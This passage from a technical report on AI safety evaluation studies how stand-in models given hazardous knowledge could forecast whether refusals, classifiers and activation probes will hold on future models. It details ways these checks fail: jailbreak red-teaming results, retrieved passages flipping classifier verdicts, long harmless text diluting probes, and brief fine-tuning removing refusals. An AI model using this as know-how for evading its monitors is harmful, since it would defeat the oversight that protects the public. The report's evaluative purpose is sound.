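A model scores 1 for selectivity if it refuses only the hazardous questions, and 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often. Across 24 models, those with more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54). So knowledge and willingness to answer may not be independent, and a successor model might refuse fewer harmless questions because it knows more. The evidence is indirect, since the less knowledgeable models had also learned more wrong answers, and their training tied refusals to those answers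 in a way that ordinary refusal training doesn't.

### Matching refusals before the test

The simplest way to use the benign-training control is to subtract its loss of refusals from the stand-in's, but this fails when the control's loss is large. If the control already complies with 95% of requests, the stand-in can comply with at most five percentage points more, however much the hazardous knowledge affects refusals. The tester therefore has to restore refusals before the test.

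The tester should use the control to decide how much refusal training to give. Suppose the original model complies with 20% of requests and the control with 50%. The tester trains the control on examples of refusals until it complies with only 20%, then trains the stand-in on the same examples for the same number of steps. If the stand-in then complies with 28%, the extra eight percentage points probably come from the hazardous papers. If the tester instead kept training the stand-in until it also reached 20%, the test would no longer show any effect of the knowledge on refusals.

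Training a copy of the model on false papers, with the same refusal examples, can help show whether those eight points come from the subject's vocabulary or its facts.

Restoration can also make a model refuse too much. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless questions. To check for this, the tester should ask the original model, the control and the stand-in the same harmless questions, including some on the hazardous subject. After restoration, the tester can use a new closed-book test and a new helpful-only version to check whether the stand-in still has its knowledge.

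The tester should compare the control with the original model on each subject and under the attacks the red team will use, not only on average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) warns that a model can meet an average safety target while doing much worse on a small, important group of requests. Models that look similar on plain requests can also differ more under attack. The method in *SafeAnchor* led a rival by 17.8 points on plain requests and by 23.8 points against automated attacks.

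Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. An eight-point difference between one stand-in and one control could therefore be due to chance, so the tester needs several copies of each.

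A developer can avoid much of this repair work if it still has a version of the model from before refusal training. It can train that version on the hazardous papers and then run its usual refusal training. The control model goes through the same steps with harmless papers. This costs more but follows the usual order of development, so it is probably the best way to build a trained stand-in, though no one has yet compared such a stand-in with a real successor.

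### Keeping a trained stand-in secure

A trained stand-in is dangerous in itself, because anyone who copies its weights has the hazardous knowledge and can remove the refusals with a little more training. Wallace and colleagues did not release the weights of their worst-case model. Lee and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through a company's interface, and their protection doesn't cover an attacker who has the weights.

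The developer should guard a stand-in as closely as it would guard the successor whose knowledge it imitates. Outside red-teamers don't need the weights, because they can work through an interface. Repeating the training to control for chance makes security harder, because five runs produce five hazardous models, plus any intermediate versions the training software saves, and the developer has to track and delete them all. If the developer used LoRA, it can store the correction separately from the original model and remove it after the test, but the correction is a small file, so it is easy to copy.

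When a test uses retrieved knowledge, the developer can disconnect the documents afterwards, and the model is unchanged. The developer still has to protect any logs of the model's answers and the document collection itself, especially if experts have selected and organised papers that were previously scattered.

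## What input and output classifiers can see

Even when a stand-in model's refusals are intact, testing the classifiers around it can give a misleading forecast. Each classifier reads a different part of the conversation, so only some of them see a document placed in the prompt. Training the knowledge into the model adds no text to the conversation, but it changes the activations that a probe reads.

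| Design | What it reads | What documents change | Can the tester hide the documents from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, request only | The user's request | Nothing | No need |
| Input classifier, whole prompt | The request, the developer's instructions and any documents | The text it judges | Yes |
| Output classifier | The answer alone | The wording of the answer | No need |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the answer | The prompt and the wording of the answer | Yes |
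| Activation probe | The assistant's internal activations | The activations | No |

A tester can send a text classifier a copy of the conversation with the documents removed. This doesn't work for a probe on the assistant's activations, because the assistant has to process the documents to use them, and they affect its later activations.

### Why a document can set off an alarm

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reproduces the instructions that an input classifier at Anthropic receives with each conversation. The classifier has to judge whether any message, or the developer's instructions to the assistant, requests or provides information useful for chemical weapons. A hazardous paper in the prompt provides such information whatever the user asks. The classifier can therefore block a disguised question when the stand-in receives it with the paper, but pass the same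 question when a successor receives it without the paper.

Even a harmless paper might trigger a block if it is technical enough. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, but only 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU. The researchers attribute these false positives to the classifiers' limited understanding of the subject, and larger classifiers generally produced fewer of them.

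Ordinary encyclopaedia text tends to have the opposite effect. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of gpt-oss as classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, with rates for individual classifiers from 3% to 24%. In 72% of the changes, the classifier missed a request that it had caught without the passages.

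She et al. also had eight models write a total of 54,179 answers from the passages. Each classifier judged each answer twice, together with the request, once with the passages shown and once with them withheld. The paper calls these output classifiers, but in this report's terms they are exchange classifiers. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. Of 150 changes the researchers checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

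With harmless requests, most of the changed verdicts went from a false alarm to a correct pass. She et al. suggest that classifiers associate informative text with safety. Hazardous papers should have the opposite effect, as dangerous web pages did when Nawal et al. paired them with neutral requests. An input classifier that reads documents could therefore be too lenient in a control run with gardening articles and too strict in the run with hazardous papers. The tester would mistake this difference for an effect of knowledge, so it is best to withhold the documents from the input classifier in every run.

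Telling the classifier to ignore the documents doesn't solve the problem. When She et al. tried this, three of the five input classifiers changed fewer verdicts, but in four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Using fewer documents doesn't solve it either, because a single passage caused most of the effect.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its classifiers on questions and answers that a language model wrote from a "constitution", the company's term for a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checked the input, and another checked the answer as the assistant wrote it, without seeing the input. Sharma and colleagues reported tests of two versions of this system in January 2025.

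Anthropic built the prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. About 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. Nobody got all ten target questions answered with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the company could not have used it in a product.

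The improved version used classifiers built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal training alone, automated attacks using ten questions about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time. Adding the classifiers cut this to under 5% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues expected the classifiers to be important for more capable systems, such as those that need ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 is Anthropic's safety level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore also a kind of stand-in for these systems, but without added knowledge.

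The attacks in the automated test also depended on what current models knew, because the researchers removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This is sensible when measuring present risk, but it excludes prompts that would produce dangerous answers only from a more knowledgeable successor. A tester who adds knowledge to a stand-in should repeat the selection with the discarded prompts included, using the stand-in's helpful-only version.

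### Why the newer version reads the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses of separate input and output classifiers. A harmful request may be hard to recognise until the assistant starts to answer it, and an answer may look harmless without the request. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the answer in light of the prompt as the assistant writes.

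Red-teamers tested four systems by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. In the cost column, 100 represents the extra computing that the older design needs.

| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per million attempts | Cost |
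|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The cost savings are clear, but the evidence for better security comes from very few successful attacks. Red-teamers found two high-risk attacks in 226,000 attempts in one test and one in 198,000 in another. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in each, so the drop could partly be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems. The times that red-teamers reported give some support for the security gains. Four attacks on the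 older system got all eight questions answered with half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the single exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The guarded models differed as well. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because the earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. In that work, refusal training cut the success of a sample of red-team prompts from about 16% to 14%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But that comparison used only one model, so it doesn't show that the same classifiers would do equally well around a model that knows more. In tests by She and colleagues, the same classifier changed its verdicts more often on some models' answers than on others', so results may not carry over easily from one model to another.

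Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether their guarded models had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but they tested the last system on a model it was meant to protect, running it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not aim to predict how it would perform on a later model.

Such forecasts may be too optimistic if successors cope better with attacks than present models do. Some attacks that get past classifiers also confuse the assistant. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of GPQA questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the poor answers models give under these attacks look more suspicious and so are easier for an output classifier to catch. A successor that can handle the same attacks without getting confused might give clearer answers that look less suspicious. Giving a stand-in documents or training it on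 papers would not give it that ability.

With exchange classifiers, removing the documents from the input classifier's copy of the prompt is no longer enough to hide them, because the exchange classifier reads the prompt too. The tester should also instruct the stand-in not to mention its sources. A successor answering from memory wouldn't write "according to the second paper", and a classifier might react to that phrase.

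### Whether quotation is easier to catch

A stand-in with documents can copy whole passages into its answers, while a successor would mostly use its own words. To find out how much this matters, the tester first has to measure the copying. Two measures from research on automatic summaries work for this purpose. If an answer has *n* words and shares passages of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on with the documents, then

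$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i^2$$

Coverage is the share of the answer that also appears in the documents, and density is higher when the shared passages are long. A 100-word answer that copies one 40-word passage has a coverage of 0.4 and a density of 16. An answer of the same length that shares 40 scattered single words has the same coverage but a density of only 0.4. The tester needs both figures because any two texts on the same subject share many words.

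No published experiment appears to have tested whether classifiers catch copied passages more readily than a paraphrase or a synthesis of several sources, so the earlier prediction that they do is an inference. The false alarms on GPQA support it somewhat, since they suggest that dense technical language alone can trigger a classifier. But Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier largely on model-written answers, along with paraphrases and translations of them. Journal passages may resemble that training data less than an assistant's own prose does, which would make them harder to classify.

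Nawal and colleagues found slightly better detection with fetched pages, but this doesn't settle the question, because the answers they checked for copying took little of their wording from the page.

A fairly simple direct test would be to run the same output classifier on the same hazardous facts written in three forms of equal length: quoted from the source, reworded, and combined with facts from other sources. The classifier would also judge harmless facts in the same three forms, to measure false alarms. If it caught 95% of the quotations but only 80% of the combined versions, it would miss about a quarter as many harmful answers from a stand-in that mostly quoted as from a successor that mostly combined.

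Copying can also inflate an answer's harmfulness score. Sharma and colleagues graded answers by counting how many expected details they contained. Some of the red-teamers' best results were answers that scored well because of their length, and the researchers believe many of these were much less useful than a helpful-only model's answers. A stand-in that copies several pages could score highly in the same way, which is another reason to have an expert check the answers.

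### Probes and long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) show how much a long prompt can affect a probe. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones in which a request came before, after or among large amounts of computer code.

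The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the list of activations at token *j*, *w* is the probe's learned weights, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 2, and the probe raises an alarm if the average score is above zero. If the tester adds 5,000 harmless tokens that each score −0.5, the average falls to about −0.48 and the probe misses the request.

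The table compares four ways of combining the scores. "Missed" is the share of long prompts containing an attack that the probe failed to flag, and "false alarms" is the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged.

| How the probe combines its scores | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards tokens the probe treats as important | 87.88% | 0.0% |
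| Highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single scores, with 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.14% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that uses the highest-scoring run of ten tokens. Training a weighted-average probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its miss rate to 1.34%, but required 22 times the resources.

Harmless control documents in a stand-in's prompt may dilute a harmful request, so that a probe that averages scores across the prompt misses it. Hazardous documents may trigger a probe that uses the highest-scoring passage, even when the request is innocent. A successor answering a short question from memory would cause neither error. Dilution should be weaker than in the Gemini tests, where the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far more than a few papers. The Gemini study tested only prompts, so it doesn't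 show how documents affect a probe applied to the answer.

Anthropic's newest system uses a probe on the answer as well. It reads the activations as Claude writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If documents lower the probe's score too far, the exchange classifier never receives the conversation. Documents that raise the probe's score also raise the final score, even if the tester has hidden them from the exchange classifier. A tester who records only the final decision can't tell where an error came from.

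A partial remedy is to have the stand-in write its answer with the documents, then give the model only the request and the finished answer, and run the probe on its activations as it reads them. The documents can then affect the probe only through the wording of the answer. But the model is reading an answer it might not have been able to write without the documents, so its activations may differ from those of a successor recalling the facts. Nobody seems to have checked how large this difference is.

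### Probes on retrained models

Some probes still work surprisingly well after the model is retrained. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and reused them, unchanged, on two later versions of each. One version was trained on another model's written reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat model. The direction in the activations that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the later versions.

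Tsatsos measured the probes with AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Across two sets of prompts, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, so the probes worked about as well as before. They were not very precise to begin with, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reaches a less reassuring result because it uses a different measure. It examines how often an unchanged probe raises false alarms at a fixed threshold after small LoRA updates to the model. A probe can fail this test even with a perfect AUC. Suppose harmless prompts score −1 and harmful ones 3, so a threshold of zero separates them. If training adds 2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but harmless prompts now score 1 and the probe flags everything.

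Training on safety data disturbed these thresholds more than training on general instructions did, and the damage was greater after 25 steps than after 100 or 400. The comparison between types of training is uncertain because one of the two safety datasets overlapped with the test data. Still, restoring a stand-in's refusals after teaching it hazardous knowledge could make an old probe unreliable, even if the refusal training is short.

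The information that a probe needs usually remains in the model after an update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes retrained on the updated model recover most of the lost performance. Training aimed at privacy did the most damage to probes for private information. Training on hazardous biology might likewise do the most damage to probes for hazardous biology, but this is an inference.

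Where the probe is applied may also matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship still worked well on the text itself after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They carried over less well at the point where the model forms its answer. If the same is true of hazardous requests, a probe on the user's question should carry over better than one on the beginning of the answer.

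The tester should fit a new probe to the trained stand-in after all the training is finished, then set the probe's threshold on harmless conversations so that it has the same false-alarm rate as the original probe. To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues similarly set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The benign-training control also needs its own probe.

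A stand-in given documents has the same weights as the current model, so the existing probe still fits it. Refitting the probe on prompts with documents would make the test less realistic, because the successor's probe wouldn't need to handle documents. For probes that read the request, the tester can run the model without documents.

### What to log

The tester should save the exact text each classifier received, including the developer's instructions and any documents, together with the score and the threshold. The score is needed because the verdict is a pass whether the score is just under the threshold or far below it. For a probe, the tester should also record which layers and tokens the probe read, and whether they refitted it after training.

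If a classifier can stop an answer partway, the log should record where it did so. In one test of about 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 answers that revealed harmful information before the output classifier stopped them. The tester should grade the part of the answer a user would have seen.

Each request should go through the input classifier twice, once with the documents shown and once with them withheld. The same applies to the exchange classifier, using one fixed answer for both runs. In this invented example, an input classifier judges 200 harmful requests:

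| | Blocked with documents withheld | Passed with documents withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked with documents shown | 90 | 60 |
| Passed with documents shown | 10 | 40 |

The classifier blocks 75% of requests when the documents are shown and 50% when they are withheld. The totals differ by 25 percentage points, but the verdict changes for 70 requests, or 35%. Ten of these requests pass only when the documents are shown, which can't be seen from the totals. They may indicate a real weakness if users can attach their own documents.

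The tester should use the 50% as the forecast for a successor that answers from memory. If the successor will also have a search tool, and the developer plans to let the input classifier read the retrieved text, the tester should use the result with documents shown for conversations that involve a search.

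## What larger and later models show about the predictions

Only tests on a more capable model can show whether predictions from tests on a stand-in were right. No published study appears to have built a stand-in with added hazardous knowledge, tested safeguards on it and then repeated the tests on a later model. The closest evidence comes from larger models in the same family and from results that developers and outside testers have reported for successive releases.

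### Larger models of the same family

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, studied two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, counting the option each model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide what the model knew. They measured compliance with 283 open questions about biological weapons, written by another language model. They then trained the models to stop refusing and repeated both measurements.

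The table multiplies the two measurements, using the rounded figures in the paper. The safety gap is the difference between the last two columns.

| Model | WMDP-Bio score | Compliance | Product | Product without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 3% | 2% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 39% | 32% | 66% |
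| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 3% | 3% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% | 74% | 38% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 43% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 20% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% | 21% | 18% | 77% |

The gap generally widens with size, but for different reasons in Llama and Qwen. The smallest and largest Llama models are both nearly harmless with their refusals intact. Without refusals, the largest scores about 1.5 times as high on WMDP-Bio as the smallest and complies about 1.4 times as often, so knowledge accounts for only part of the widening. In Qwen, the gap widens by 57 percentage points between the 1.5B and 72B models, and 33 of those points come from the larger model refusing more.

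WMDP-Bio probably understates how much knowledge grows with model size, because a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 51% but may know very little. The product can also overstate the danger, because WMDP's questions are mostly harmless and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds that its small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

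### What a perfect stand-in would have predicted

These figures allow a rough check of the idea of a knowledge stand-in. Suppose a tester could give each model the WMDP-Bio score of the next larger model without changing its refusals. The forecast for the larger model would then be the larger model's score multiplied by the smaller model's compliance.

| Step | Smaller model as it is | Forecast with added knowledge | Larger model |
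|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 8B to 3.1-70B | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1-70B to 405B | 32% | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen 1.5B to 7B | 50% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen 7B to 32B | 32% | 35% | 16% |
| Qwen 32B to 72B | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Adding knowledge improved the forecast in two of the eight steps, made it worse in three and made no visible difference in the other three. The large errors all come from changes in compliance. For example, a tester working from Llama-3.1-8B would have predicted almost no harmful answers from the 70B model, which complied with 39% of the requests. A real stand-in would predict less accurately than this ideal one if the documents or the training also changed how often it refused.

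However, a larger sibling is an imperfect substitute for a successor. Meta and Alibaba built several sizes of model at about the same time, so the siblings probably share much of their training data and safety training, while a successor may have new versions of both. A larger sibling also differs from the smaller model in both reasoning and knowledge. None of the tests included classifiers, and two families are too few to establish a general pattern.

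Llama-3.1-70B and the later Llama-3.3-70B come closer to a comparison between generations. They are the same size and have almost the same WMDP-Bio score, but Llama-3.1-70B complied with 39% of the requests and Llama-3.3-70B with 18%. The developer must have changed something other than the knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures.

The toolkit's results also support the prediction that training weakens refusals, even in a large model. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 3% to 77% in the 405B model and from 21% to 94% in Qwen2.5-72B. Their WMDP-Bio scores fell by at most four points. Developers therefore need the benign-training control as much for a large stand-in as for a small one.

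### Records of successive releases

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests commercial models with their safeguards in place. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new method. The institute doesn't name the systems or say whether they came from the same company.

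If more knowledge made safeguards weaker, the newer system should have been easier to defeat, unless something else had changed. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as refusal training and monitoring. Protection also varied within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that defeating the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had put more work into defending biology, so a model can be best protected on a subject it knows well.

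Across models, scores on GPQA explained only 9.7% of the variation in resistance to attack. GPQA tests general science, and the attacks came from a public competition on the security of AI agents, so this result is weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in particular. It does suggest that a successor's greater ability won't protect it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, greater ability could even weaken safeguards, because a capable model may understand an encoded conversation that a weaker monitoring model can't read. Adding biology papers to an older model wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the older model may not understand the conversation either.

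Models of about the same age differ just as much. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would need to spend to find an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Automated tests found one that worked in every field on xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for under $300. The tests found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,000. These estimates apply only to FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might spend much less. But the costs for the four models differ by more than a hundredfold, which is hard to explain by differences in their chemistry or biology knowledge.

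OpenAI has published the clearest comparison between a model and its successor. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack tests designed to get past refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused more often even though it is much better at cyberattacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in an outside test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while Sol solved 34.

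Part of the improvement in refusals may come from the choice of prompts. The system card describes a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly on them. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of all prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that defeated the older model, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on 10%. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in Astra's training. Astra also did better against separate attackers that could adapt over several turns, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

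Astra scored lower than Sol on two of SecureBio's biology tests (65.9% against 66.5%, and 61.6% against 67.6%). These scores leave out questions that a model refused, so the two models may not have answered the same ones. Still, a tester who had added a lot of biological knowledge to Sol would have prepared for an improvement that these two tests don't show. Astra did advance in cybersecurity, but largely in finding and exploiting flaws over long tasks, which a collection of papers would do little to imitate.

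### Why the records cannot settle the matter

Each successor came with new safeguards. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. It added activation probes for GPT-5.6, and new refusal training and wider monitoring for Astra. Testing has grown too. OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. Models and safeguards also changed together in Anthropic's record, since Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier systems that guarded different Claude models.

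Safeguards can also change between a test and a release. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour result therefore applies only to the version tested, which may never have been released to users.

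Let *F(M, S)* be the rate at which model *M* releases harmful answers behind safeguards *S*, with 1 for the older version and 2 for the newer. The change from one release to the next is

$$F(M_2,S_2)-F(M_1,S_1)=\big[F(M_2,S_1)-F(M_1,S_1)\big]+\big[F(M_2,S_2)-F(M_2,S_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of the new safeguards. Testing a stand-in behind today's safeguards is meant to estimate *F(M₂, S₁)*, but the published records contain only *F(M₁, S₁)* and *F(M₂, S₂)*.

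Suppose the rate falls from 2% to 1%. Behind the old safeguards, the new model might have released 6%, or 2% as before, and the new safeguards lowered that to 1%. A prediction of 6% from the stand-in would be right in the first case and three times too high in the second, but the published rates would be the same in both.

### A retrospective test

A tester could measure *F(M₂, S₁)* with two existing models. Nobody appears to have tried the design proposed below.

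The tester needs two open-weight models without refusal training, an older one and a newer one that knows clearly more about the hazardous subject. Classifiers are easy to freeze, because the same programs can check both models at the same thresholds. Refusals are part of a model's weights, so the tester has to train both models on the same refusal examples for the same number of steps. If the newer model still refuses more or less often than the older one, the tester shouldn't correct the difference, because it is one of the things the stand-ins have to predict.

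The tester then builds these systems, each with a helpful-only version:

| System | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Older model, unchanged | The simplest forecast, that nothing will change |
| Older model with documents that contain answers | Document stand-in |
| Older model with random documents, and with related ones that lack the answers | Document controls |
| Older model trained on hazardous papers | Trained stand-in |
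| Older model trained on harmless papers | Benign-training control |
| Newer model behind the same safeguards | The result to predict |
| Newer model with its developer's own safeguards | The effect of new safeguards |

For the trained systems, refusal training comes after the papers, as it would for a successor.

Both stand-ins should know as much as the newer model, but documents can easily provide too much. Suppose the newer model answers 70% of a set of questions from memory, while the older one answers 50% from memory and 95% with the right documents. Since the documents correct about nine in ten of the older model's wrong answers, the tester could reach 70% by supplying answers for only about 22% of the questions, starting with those that the newer model gets right and the older one gets wrong, and related documents for the rest. The tester would keep training the trained stand-in until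 it reaches 70% on reworded questions that weren't in the training data.

A developer making a real forecast wouldn't know the successor's score. The retrospective test therefore measures how well each method works when the developer has guessed the amount of knowledge correctly. Better guesses about the successor won't fix a method that fails even then.

All systems should receive the same requests, written before the tester has tried them on either model. Otherwise the selection effect in the GPT-6 Astra comparison could recur. Clymer and colleagues have their developer train on the red team's requests only when patching weaknesses, so that the safeguards don't fit only that team's strategies. A retrospective test should follow this rule and also switch off patching, or the systems tested last will have stronger safeguards than those tested first. Human red-teamers improve with practice,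 so different teams should attack the systems in different orders, without knowing which system they are attacking.

### Comparing the errors

For each of the four steps from request to released answer, the tester divides the stand-in's rate by the newer model's. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast. Multiplying the four ratios gives the error in the overall forecast, but errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the tester should also add up their sizes:

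$$E=|\ln r_a|+|\ln r_b|+|\ln r_c|+|\ln r_d|$$

The logarithm treats a rate that is twice the correct rate and one that is half the correct rate as equally bad. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, the stand-in with hidden documents has an overall ratio of 1.125, which looks excellent, but its *E* is 1.5. The trained stand-in has an overall ratio of 1.5 and an *E* of 1.8. Adding the knowledge helps the tester only if the stand-in has a lower *E* than the unchanged older model. That model's *E* is 2.1, so both stand-ins would be worth building in this example.

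The last step needs a lot of data. In the same example, 1,000 attempts on the successor produce about 80 correct and harmful answers, and the output classifier passes eight of them. The true pass rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 17%. With 10,000 attempts, the range narrows to roughly 8–12%. If a classifier passes no answers, the tester can't calculate a ratio and should report an upper limit instead.

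The input classifier shouldn't favour either method if the tester hides the documents from it. The other three steps could:

| Step | Result that would favour documents | Result that would favour training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Documents leave compliance close to the newer model's, while the trained stand-in complies too often despite the same refusal training | The trained stand-in matches the newer model, while even related documents without answers change compliance |
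| Correct and harmful answers | The document stand-in combines facts as well as the newer model, while the trained one mostly recites them | The trained stand-in can use its facts in new questions, while the document stand-in succeeds only where it can copy |
| Output classifier | The classifier passes similar shares of answers from the document stand-in and the newer model | The classifier catches quoted answers too easily, but treats the trained stand-in's wording like the newer model's |

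The methods may well be most accurate at different steps. A developer could then use documents to predict one rate and training to predict another, provided that the combination also works on a second pair of models that wasn't used to choose it. Testing several pairs would also show whether a method's errors are consistent. A stand-in that always complies about twice as often as the newer model is still useful, because the developer can halve its rate to estimate the newer model's.

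If the predictions from both stand-ins are wrong in the same direction, the cause may be something other than knowledge, such as better reasoning. The tester could check this with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, which differ mainly in their knowledge of biology, after giving both the same chat and refusal training. If a method predicts the unfiltered model well but fails on a real newer model, it reproduces the effect of added knowledge but not of the newer model's other improvements. If it fails on the unfiltered model too, it doesn't reproduce the effect of knowledge properly either. This smaller test is probably the better one to run first, because it takes fewer resources and its result is easier to interpret.
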